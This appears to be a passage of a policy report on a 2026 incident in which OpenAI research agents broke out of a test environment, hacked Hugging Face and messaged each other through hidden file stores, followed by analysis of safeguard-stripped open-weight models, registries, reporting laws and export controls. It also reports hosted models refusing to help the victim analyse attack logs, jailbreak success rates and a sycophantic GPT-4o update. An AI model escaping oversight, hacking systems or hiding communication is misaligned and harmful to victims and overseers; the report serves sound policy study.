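| 5 | OpenAI's staff find odd activity on an internal server, open a security incident and rebuild the server |
| 9–13 | The agents carry out the attack |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, with the attacker still unknown |
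| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert, and staff start stopping the test |
| 20 | The companies compare evidence and connect their two investigations |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly names the models involved |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company uses language models to sort through its security alerts, and a combination of signals the models picked out revealed the break-in. Staff closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. They also advised users to replace their access tokens. They could not say whether the attackers had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards.

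OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity. But its later report explains that the alert of 19 July concerned agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, several days after the attack had ended. Without those later actions, OpenAI might have continued to follow the story only as a worried customer.

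Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026) adds that the staff who rebuilt the server on 5 July did not know that agents had been using it to message one another.

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations by matching records. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had kept in an account on an outside storage service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after finding that an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

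No one identified a model from its behaviour. Lineage tests need a model's weights or its answers to chosen prompts, and Hugging Face had only a record of actions. In a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company explains that it reconstructed the attack from logs the agents had left on a service for running code. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts about 17,600 recovered actions. The company was lucky to have these logs, because a more careful attacker might have wiped them.

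OpenAI could name the models because it knew which ones it had been running. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model it never meant to release. If a criminal had run an altered open-weight model on rented servers, investigators might have found the same kind of clues, a storage account and some stolen passwords, without a company that had run the model and could recognise them.

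One success doesn't show how often such tracing works. The operator was a large company that kept detailed records and came forward. Attacks that nobody connects to an AI model may never be counted as AI incidents.

### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack as well, since nobody could quickly read more than 17,000 logged events. Its staff first sent the logs to leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell a victim from an attacker.

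The staff turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on their own machines. They say this let them do in hours what would usually take days. It also kept the attackers' data, including live credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but insists that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

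Providers can also solve the problem by making exceptions for people they have vetted. OpenAI did this afterwards by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams wider use of its models. This access would have been more useful a week earlier, and a small company under attack may not get such an exception in time.

The episode was soon cited in the debate over open weights. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, used it on 19 July to argue that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese ones perform. The next day, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers had been American models with their refusals reduced.

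### What OpenAI switched off

OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. By the next day they had blocked the test from starting again. They also removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 file stores the agents had used for messages, and cut off most of the research system's internet access.

Withdrawing the research model took longer. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models and locked away the weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down one more version, which had little traffic and which staff had not identified earlier.

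This was close to the easiest possible withdrawal, because the model had never left OpenAI, only a few employees used it, and the company controlled the machines. Even so, OpenAI didn't find the last running version until ten days after the alert. The hard part was knowing what was running where, and a good internal register would have made that easier. OpenAI could find the derivatives in its own records, which was a large advantage over anyone tracing models on a public hub.

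OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale, explaining that the agents in the test ran without the commercial version's safeguards. This explanation is reasonable, though limited, and it shows that even with a hosted model, it may be more useful to switch off a particular configuration than a set of weights.

OpenAI reported the flaws its models had found to the maker of the server software, and said it was notifying the owners of other services where agents had used exposed credentials. It said four outside accounts were involved in the Hugging Face attack.

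Both companies published a lot, whatever the law required of them. Hugging Face followed its first disclosure with a technical account on 27 July. On 26 August, OpenAI issued its own report, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and June and the entire shutdown, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of them.

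OpenAI also revised its description of the incident as it learned more, for instance by adding the four outside accounts. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends such changes because a dated correction preserves what a company knew and when.

### GLM-5.3 after its release

The same summer, Z.ai had far less control over its model GLM-5.3, because it could not withdraw the weights once it had published them. It announced the model on 14 August and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave early access only to selected security partners. It then published them under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

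A month after the release, researchers at Anthropic reported that simple techniques for getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards worked in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with safeguards in place. When the researchers removed GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

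Z.ai can respond to such findings by strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards on its own servers, but anyone who downloaded the model keeps that version unless they choose to replace it, which a criminal has no reason to do.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only hosted models, so it benefits if people conclude that open weights are dangerous. But others have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is capable. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI, the American government's testing centre, as calling it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular set it 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), that was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. Anthropic made the comparison with Claude's safeguards itself, and it covers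 only the techniques the company chose to try.

Defenders can use the same abilities. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai said it had used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Finding a vulnerability helps defenders only if somebody fixes it and users install the fix.

It is much less clear what criminals have done with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that the case for banning open weights is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after the weights were released. A lack of ability would not explain the absence of such reports, since in Anthropic's tests the model built working attacks on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56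 for the company's own Claude Mythos Preview.

Lambert's observation is some evidence against a wave of spectacular attacks, which would have been hard to miss, but it is weak evidence about quieter ones. In July, a well-equipped victim with thousands of logged actions could not tell which model had attacked it. Somebody running GLM-5.3 on a private machine leaves no record with Z.ai, and may well leave no record elsewhere that names the model. A month is also a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack, and for the victim to discover it and publish an investigation.

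### One takedown and many survivors

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had stripped out its safeguards and advertised it for "offensive cyber". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers what was left on the site a month later.

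The same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards. It had the same name as the removed model, minus the words about offensive use. Users had to accept some conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The uploader also offered an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1. Other uploaders had their own versions, including a version of GLM-5.3 described as built for offensive cybersecurity. Its makers said they had tested it by having it write working malware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

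In July the hub carried more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", about 0.2% of its catalogue. This count is a poor measure of danger. It misses models without safeguards if their uploaders didn't label them that way, and it includes many that may be too small to help with a serious attack.

The policy depends on what a model is designed for, which is hard to establish for a set of weights. Two copies of GLM-5.3 with their safeguards removed could behave almost identically even if one uploader advertises attacks and the other frank answers. If Hugging Face acts mainly on the advertising, uploaders can comply by changing the description. Stokel-Walker's findings fit that pattern, but a single removal without a stated reason cannot prove it.

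There is little evidence on how often removed models come back. The surviving version from the same uploader is the closest thing to a re-upload in this case, but we don't know whether its weights match the removed version's. A hub could block identical copies by keeping hashes of the models it removes, but a compressed copy would have a different hash. A lineage test could still show that a new upload came from GLM-5.3, but harmless adaptations come from it too, so the hub would have to test how the model behaves to tell them apart.

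Removal is more straightforward when a repository is clearly malicious. In May 2026 somebody uploaded a fake OpenAI project that stole users' passwords, and it rose to the top of Hugging Face's trending list. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) says it reached 244,000 users before the security firm HiddenLayer reported it and Hugging Face took it down. The true number of victims may be much lower, since automated downloads inflate Hugging Face's counts. Scanning the uploaded files would not have revealed the password-stealing program, because the repository fetched it from elsewhere only when a user ran the project.

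Taking the repository down protected people who had not yet found it. Those who had already found it had to learn what had happened and change their passwords. They had a reason to cooperate because the program was harming them, but someone who downloaded a model to attack other people will ignore a warning.

### Remedies for hosted and downloaded models

The cases suggest what can be done at each step, from before a model's release to after an attack.

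| Step | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access at first | The provider can admit only vetted users, for as long as it likes | The developer can delay publishing the weights |
| Notice misuse | The provider can monitor requests | The victim or a server company may notice something |
| Cut off a user | The provider closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Repair safeguards | The provider updates the model for everyone | The developer publishes a new version, which users can ignore |
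| Withdraw the model | The provider switches it off | Hubs delist it, and existing copies keep working |
| Warn people | The provider can write to its customers | Hubs and developers post notices and contact the users they know of |
| Defend the targets | Software makers fix flaws and users install the fixes | The same |

The powers in the middle column help only if a provider uses them. OpenAI had all of them in July, but it had deliberately turned off the safeguards it uses for customers, and it learned of the attack late. Closing an account may also do little against someone who can open another. But a provider can repeat all these measures, so if it fails to stop a misuse at first, it can still stop it later.

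For downloaded models, most control comes before release. Delisting a model afterwards still helps, mainly by making it harder to find for people who lack the skill or patience to alter one themselves. Nothing in these cases suggests that software for running models checks whether they have been withdrawn, as a browser can check for a revoked certificate. The main remedy left is to defend the systems that somebody might attack.

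That defence works only for a limited time. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after announcing that model, the company was warning about a downloadable one with similar skills. AISI estimates that open-weight models now lag by 4 to 7 months on cyberattack skills, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the lag keeps shrinking, defenders will have less time between when a new ability first appears and when anyone with the hardware can use it.

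### Whether hubs should host them

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a hub full of models without safeguards is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from offering the altered models to everyone. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, also objects that such models give anyone leading capabilities, whatever their intent.

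Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards and calls them "censorship", replies that a model without them becomes an "answering machine" and that this does not make its users criminals. Hugging Face's experience in July gives this argument some weight, since hosted models refused to help the victim of a crime. But as far as Hugging Face's account shows, GLM-5.2 did the job just as Z.ai had published it, so the case supports open weights more than it supports removing any safeguards they have. Even Andy Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

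A July 2026 column in Lawfare takes a third position. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should focus on securing public and private systems. The argument is persuasive about skilled attackers, who need only one copy from anywhere. It is less persuasive about takedowns' main target, the larger number of bad actors who will use whatever model is easiest to find.

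Nobody knows how large that second group is or how many of its members give up when a model disappears from the main hub. Hugging Face could help by publishing what it removes, with the reasons and file hashes. Researchers could look for the same files elsewhere and count how many people download them there.

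## Registries, reporting duties and limits on open weights in law

In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face largely decided for themselves what to disclose, and Hugging Face sets its own rules on which models to remove. Laws can turn such choices into duties with deadlines and fines. The main laws so far apply to developers of very large models and to companies that offer AI services to the public. They mostly do not cover people who download a model, alter it and share it.

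### Two proposals for a register

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposed that governments register every model at least slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the weights. It would be unlawful for companies, public bodies or individuals to deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. A developer that filed false information could lose its registration, and its customers would then have to stop using the model.

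A year later, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out the details, with Hadfield as a co-author. Developers would register a model before giving the public any access to it, whether as a hosted service or as a download. As an example, they suggested covering any model that met one of four conditions:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- The training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens.
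- The model uses at least 10¹² weights at a time when it runs.
- Training took at least 10²³ operations, and the model was trained mainly on data about a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or had been shown to make harm in that field easier.

By their estimate, no model released before 2024 met any of the first three. Each entry would name a legally recognised organisation with an emergency contact, and describe the model's size and design, its training data, the computing used, the protection of its weights, its test results and whether the weights were public. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. Several versions of a model could share one entry, and a new version would need a full filing only if it clearly exceeded the others, for example by 20% in size. The government would run the register and keep sensitive details confidential.

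The two proposals differ less than their tone suggests. Neither includes a licence or a safety standard. The 2024 version also relies mainly on customers, who would have to check that a model was registered, and only secondarily on fines set as a percentage of the developer's turnover. But it is aimed mainly at business customers, whereas the 2023 ban would expressly have covered individuals.

Both work best when a customer buys from a company. Somebody who downloads an altered model from a pseudonymous account has no supplier to ask, and the uploader may have no legal organisation to register. Hadfield and colleagues expected some people to evade registration and thought the evasion would help reveal who deserved closer scrutiny. That is plausible for a company selling an unregistered model, but evasion doesn't help identify somebody who keeps a copy on a private server until the copy is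 found.

### The duties that governments adopted

None of the main laws since then forbids the general public to use an unregistered model. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act includes a register of "high-risk" systems, which are classified by their use, for instance in education or policing. Public authorities will not be allowed to use a high-risk system that is missing from the register, which is a narrow version of the Carnegie ban. The EU has postponed these rules until at least December 2027.

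The table lists the main duties as of early December 2026. It includes New York's RAISE Act because Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, although its duties do not begin until 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who must file or report | Time allowed | To whom | What the public sees | Are people who alter a model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks to notify a model; serious incidents "without undue delay" | European Commission | A list of these models and a summary of each one's training data | Only if altering it takes over a third of the original computing |
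| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | 15 days for an incident; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority if danger is imminent | Reports on new models and, from larger developers, a safety plan | Only if they use over 10²⁶ operations themselves |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers of such models | 72 hours for an incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety plans | Broadly as in California |
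| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Filing before launch; illegal output promptly | Cyberspace authorities | Names and numbers of filed services | Yes, if they offer the altered model as such a service |

The EU threshold is a tenth of the American ones, so it covers more models. The EU's deadline for reporting incidents is vague, but a voluntary code of practice sets more definite ones for companies that sign it. These companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

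In July, OpenAI publicly named its models a day after connecting its agents to the break-in, which would have met any of these deadlines if it had counted as a report. But the attack had been over for a week by the time OpenAI made that connection. The deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so a reporting duty does little to make a company notice what its models are doing.

Whether California's law covered the break-in is also debatable. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and the model was not in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test at the time, so lawyers could argue either way. Hugging Face had no duty to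 report under SB 53 because it was a victim and not a developer of models the law covers, though California must also accept reports from the public.

### Where altered models fall through

Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that trains an existing model further becomes the provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of the operations used to train the original. Its duties then cover the changes it made. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 10²⁵, so a company that uses 2 × 10²⁵ becomes a provider and one that uses 10²⁴ does not.

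The amount of computing a company uses to modify a model is a reasonable measure of how much it has added to the model's abilities, but a poor measure of the added danger. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing, so the uploader who stripped the safeguards from GLM-5.3 would almost certainly fall below the European and American limits, even though the change mattered a great deal to anyone planning an attack.

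China's rules apply to the service instead. A firm that offered the same altered model to the Chinese public as a chatbot would probably have to file it with regulators, even if the alteration took little computing. The 2023 rules on generative AI do not cover development work that never reaches the public, and they were not written for someone who uploads a model to a foreign hub without running a service.

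Other laws may still apply in all these places. Using an altered model to break into a computer is a crime, and knowingly supplying one for that purpose may be too. But prosecutors first have to identify the person responsible, and the filing systems help little with that.

### What the filing figures show

China publishes the most numbers. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) lists 1,245 filed services as of 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications had completed a simpler registration with local offices, which is for products that directly call an already filed model. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In ten months, filed services grew by two-thirds and registered applications more than doubled.

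Applications already online must also show the name and the filing or registration number of the service they use, either prominently or on the product's details page. If companies comply, a user who receives dangerous advice from an app can find out which model produced it and who filed that model. This is stronger provenance than the optional parent field on a Hugging Face model card, although it identifies a service rather than a particular set of weights.

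These totals count only the services that completed the process. They don't show how many should have filed and did not, how many apps display the number, or whether the information in the files is correct. The growth could equally reflect stricter enforcement or a growing market.

Even less evidence is available elsewhere. California keeps individual incident reports confidential, and its Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised summaries until January 2027. These laws establish who has authority and who has duties, but judging whether developers comply would require counts of reports, audits and fines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of rules and practice in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, gives some reason to doubt that they do. It found large differences in developers' safety practices and no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced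 model openly.

### Where export controls can reach

Governments can also try to stop weights from spreading. The United States and China have used export controls more than any other tool for this. These controls require a licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can work only at the right chokepoints.

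Hosted models are the easiest for governments to restrict. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Khawam reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers worldwide. The order took effect quickly, but it cut off every American entitled to use the models.

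A US rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of some closed models but exempted publicly released weights, as *The open weight paradox* explains. The exemption kept the rule from applying to open research, but it also let developers escape the control by publishing their weights. The government abandoned the rule that May.

In October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television as saying that the controls would cover transferring the underlying technology or deploying it on foreign servers, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

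The list was still a draft when public comments closed on 15 November, but a temporary duty to register exports began at once. Under the Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 48 (2026), a company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control. The company states on the form who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose. These details are easier to provide for a contract with one foreign customer than for a public download, because nobody knows in advance who will download the technology.

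The Chinese government apparently does not want to end open releases. In an interview carried by CCTV News (2026), a ministry spokesperson promised automatic permits for open-sourcing AI, with near-immediate approval. According to the state-affiliated account reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), both companies had completed registration within a week. But the draft would forbid exporting models trained on what the government classes as "core data" and restrict exporting those trained on "important data". It would also ban exports of technology for AI-driven malware and restrict AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities.

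That last item describes one of GLM-5.3's main strengths. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it does not cover the weights that Z.ai released in August, but it could affect a successor. Webster (2026) argued that summer, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that China's leaders wanted both openness and control and had not settled how to balance them. The October draft seems to be an attempt at both, and much depends on how officials apply the automatic permits.

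The chips that run large models are another point of control. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, against using American chips through rented servers in third countries. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). This could help investigators find out who is using a rented server, but it won't help with servers in countries or companies outside the rule, or with hardware that a criminal already owns.

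### Whether a ban could be enforced

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes two further measures that the US government reportedly discussed after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July. One was to put Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts American trade with named foreign organisations. The other was to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. By mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese developer of open weights over alleged copying from American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

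Liability for hosting would have reached hubs and cloud companies, which are easy to identify and have money to lose. It would have made Chinese models harder to find and rent. But a ban on private use would require a way to find out what people run on their own machines. Sharma points out that weights can't be embargoed or removed like physical equipment, and adds that a ban on downloading them may not be lawful. Every restriction Congress has enacted so far works through the government's own purchasing. In December 2025, for example, it ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

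Licensing each download would be a middle course, but the developer would have to check every customer. Just Security published an objection that licensing would destroy the core of open access and still do little about misuse at home. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), more than 230 companies and organisations oppose broad restrictions. They argue that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, while open weights let many more people find and fix flaws. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models.

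Some opponents of a ban still want developers to have duties before release. A writer in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but thinks developers of open models, like everyone else, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. According to *Responsibility follows control*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also denied wanting a ban and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The evidence from GLM-5.3 supports this position better than it supports a ban on use, because Z.ai could still delay and test the model in August but could not recall it in September. But no government can impose tests on every developer abroad.

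### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a rule against publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The best-known precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s. As an article in Lawfare recounts, the State Department refused to let him publish the source code or a paper describing the program. A federal court ruled that both were speech and that requiring permission in advance was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

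Programmers write source code partly for other people to read. Nobody can read trillions of weights that way, and the Lawfare article concludes that there is no general right to publish them. Another Lawfare article disagrees, arguing that language models are built from human expression and deserve the full protection given to "pure speech". Even on that view, the government could regulate AI systems if it showed a compelling reason and drafted the rule narrowly.

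Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, which requires officials to decide quickly, go to court themselves if they want to forbid a work, and carry the burden of proof. A licensing scheme with these protections could probably block a model with well-documented dangers, but officials could not leave an application unanswered.

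Disclosure duties face a related objection, because the First Amendment also limits when the government can make people speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI companies to publish information may be vulnerable to this objection, with California an early test case. A confidential report to a regulator may be easier to defend than a compulsory public statement. If so, the courts could push American law towards registers that only officials can read.

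### What other countries stand to lose

US or Chinese restrictions would also affect countries that build on models developed elsewhere. Much of the appeal of open weights abroad is that neither government can take back a downloaded model. Sharma cites Malaysian officials who described Chinese open models as "something you can control".

Sharma thinks that owning a copy of a model gives a country less control than it seems to. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. A country that owns a copy of a model still depends on the developer for newer versions, and over time its engineers and software may become tied to one family of models. Some of Southeast Asia's main regional models draw on both American and Chinese originals to limit this risk.

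If the United States or China alone ran a register and banned unregistered models, other countries would depend on that country even more, because its officials could make a model unusable for foreign companies that trade with it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack", in which middle-sized powers would combine open models with hardware from several suppliers. This stack would be viable only if enough of those countries agreed on common standards and pooled their purchasing.

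## Where the comparison with the web holds and where it fails

A root program has no legal power over a certificate authority, but it can put one out of business by changing which certificates a browser accepts. Whether anyone could have similar power over AI models depends on how models differ from certificates and on who, if not browsers, could refuse a harmful model.

### A name can be checked, but safety is a judgement

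An applicant for a web certificate either controls the domain name or doesn't, and any competent authority would get the same answer. No comparable test shows whether a model is safe. Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to find software flaws so that they could be fixed, and Anthropic's researchers used it to build working attacks. Both uses drew on the same ability, so the model's danger depends partly on who uses it.

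Certificate authorities have faced a version of this problem, because many people wanted them to refuse fraudulent sites. In the first quarter of 2017, Netcraft blocked phishing attacks on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates, and urged the industry to reconsider its policy. Aas (2015) had argued in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that authorities were badly placed to judge content. A site can change much faster than an authority can issue or revoke certificates, and a scammer rejected by one authority can go to another. Let's Encrypt, which Aas runs, still checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites until January 2019. Browsers warn users about such sites separately.

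A certificate for a model could record narrower facts than whether it is safe, such as who tested which version and what they found. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes something close to this. An authority would sign a certificate containing the hash of the audit documents, and could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident or if the model's behaviour drifted. Insurers, regulators and operators would see the same status. They would know who had approved a system and on what evidence, which is an improvement on a developer's unsigned claims. But somebody would still have to decide which tests are enough, and any change to the model would require a new audit.

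### A reliable record of an unreliable model

It is tempting to treat a complete record of a model's origin as a reason to trust the model. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain why that doesn't follow. Suppose a developer enters a list of all its training data in a permanent public log:

1. The list may be false, in which case the log preserves a false list.
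2. If the list is true, the training method and the computing environment still affect how the model behaves.
3. If the developer reveals those too, an outsider usually cannot confirm the record by repeating the training, because training involves randomness and would produce different weights.
4. Even with the weights, nobody has a generally effective way to find a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only in response to a secret cue.

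A system like Atlas could help with false lists and make repeating the run unnecessary, but it would not find the backdoor.

The best argument for relying on provenance anyway is that people judge most products by their maker. Allen and colleagues accept that, for data from websites, a trustworthy source is often a good substitute for checking the data. If IBM's earlier models have worked well for a bank, proof that a new one came from IBM is useful evidence about it. Such proof is of little use when the publisher is an unknown account. Provenance also helps people trace a flaw to related models, whether or not anyone had reason to trust those models.

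### Weights run without anyone's acceptance

A false certificate is useful only for convincing software that checks it, so once browsers reject it, it can no longer deceive their users, even though the file still exists. Weights, by contrast, work on any suitable machine. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026) reports that when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, one of its executives answered worries about favouritism by pointing out that weights are just numbers, which run on open software such as vLLM and SGLang on every available type of AI chip. This is reassuring about competition, but it also means that no single company can stop a model from running.

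*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it has published and which has over three million downloads a month. Licence terms are a poor substitute for being able to withdraw a model. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

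However, a model needs other things to cause harm, and other people control many of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs data-centre chips, which most users would have to rent. An agent that tries to empty bank accounts has to get past the banks. Cloud companies and banks can refuse, so a model's user may still need somebody's acceptance.

This reply is convincing for very large models and for agents that act online. It is much weaker for work that a criminal can finish in private, such as searching a program's public source code for flaws. It will also weaken over time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to oversee models in use, estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls roughly threefold each year. The survey adds that compression is giving ordinary computers abilities that once required a data centre.

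### The person who could check may be the attacker

A browser checks certificates for its user, who could lose money if the check failed. A company that downloads a model also has a reason to check it, because malware in the files would harm the company. But someone who uses a model to attack others has no reason to check it, and the victim can't, because they receive only an email, a phone call or a series of network requests, without any weights or signature. In July 2026, Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of actions by attackers but could not tell which model was behind them.

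Most existing safeguards rely on whoever runs the model to apply them. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for overseeing hosted models, such as output filters, usage limits and signed records of tool use, against opponents in different positions. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with a state's resources. Against a state that ran the model itself, none was adequate and 17 were inadequate. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, but the pattern is plausible, since an operator can switch off its own filters.

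Websites could require agents to identify themselves, which would give potential victims something to check. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) names the web PKI as the closest precedent, but notes that it holds only servers accountable and that visitors have no equivalent. Creating a system for visitors would change the web for everybody, because people now visit most sites without proving who they are. It would also do nothing about phishing emails and phone calls.

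### Anyone can make a derivative model

Browsers accept certificates from several dozen organisations. Each has passed audits and would lose most of its business if root programs removed it, so it has a strong reason to follow the rules. But anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and a banned uploader can open another account.

Supervising even a few dozen issuers has been difficult. Unmitigated Risk's *Safeguarding Internet Trust* counts a major loss of trust in an authority every 1.23 years on average. It attributes this to weak incentives, since authorities choose and pay their own auditors, and users suffer most of the harm from failures. It also criticises trusting authorities that issue only dozens or hundreds of certificates a year as broadly as those that issue millions. A similar programme for models would have to supervise far more publishers, most of them with much less to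 lose.

Nobody would have to supervise every uploader, because few organisations can train a highly capable model from scratch and a small fraction of repositories accounts for nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads. Hugging Face could audit the largest publishers and converters and label everyone else as unverified. This would protect most ordinary users, who get their models from popular accounts. It would do little to stop someone planning an attack, who needs only one copy and wouldn't be deterred by a label.

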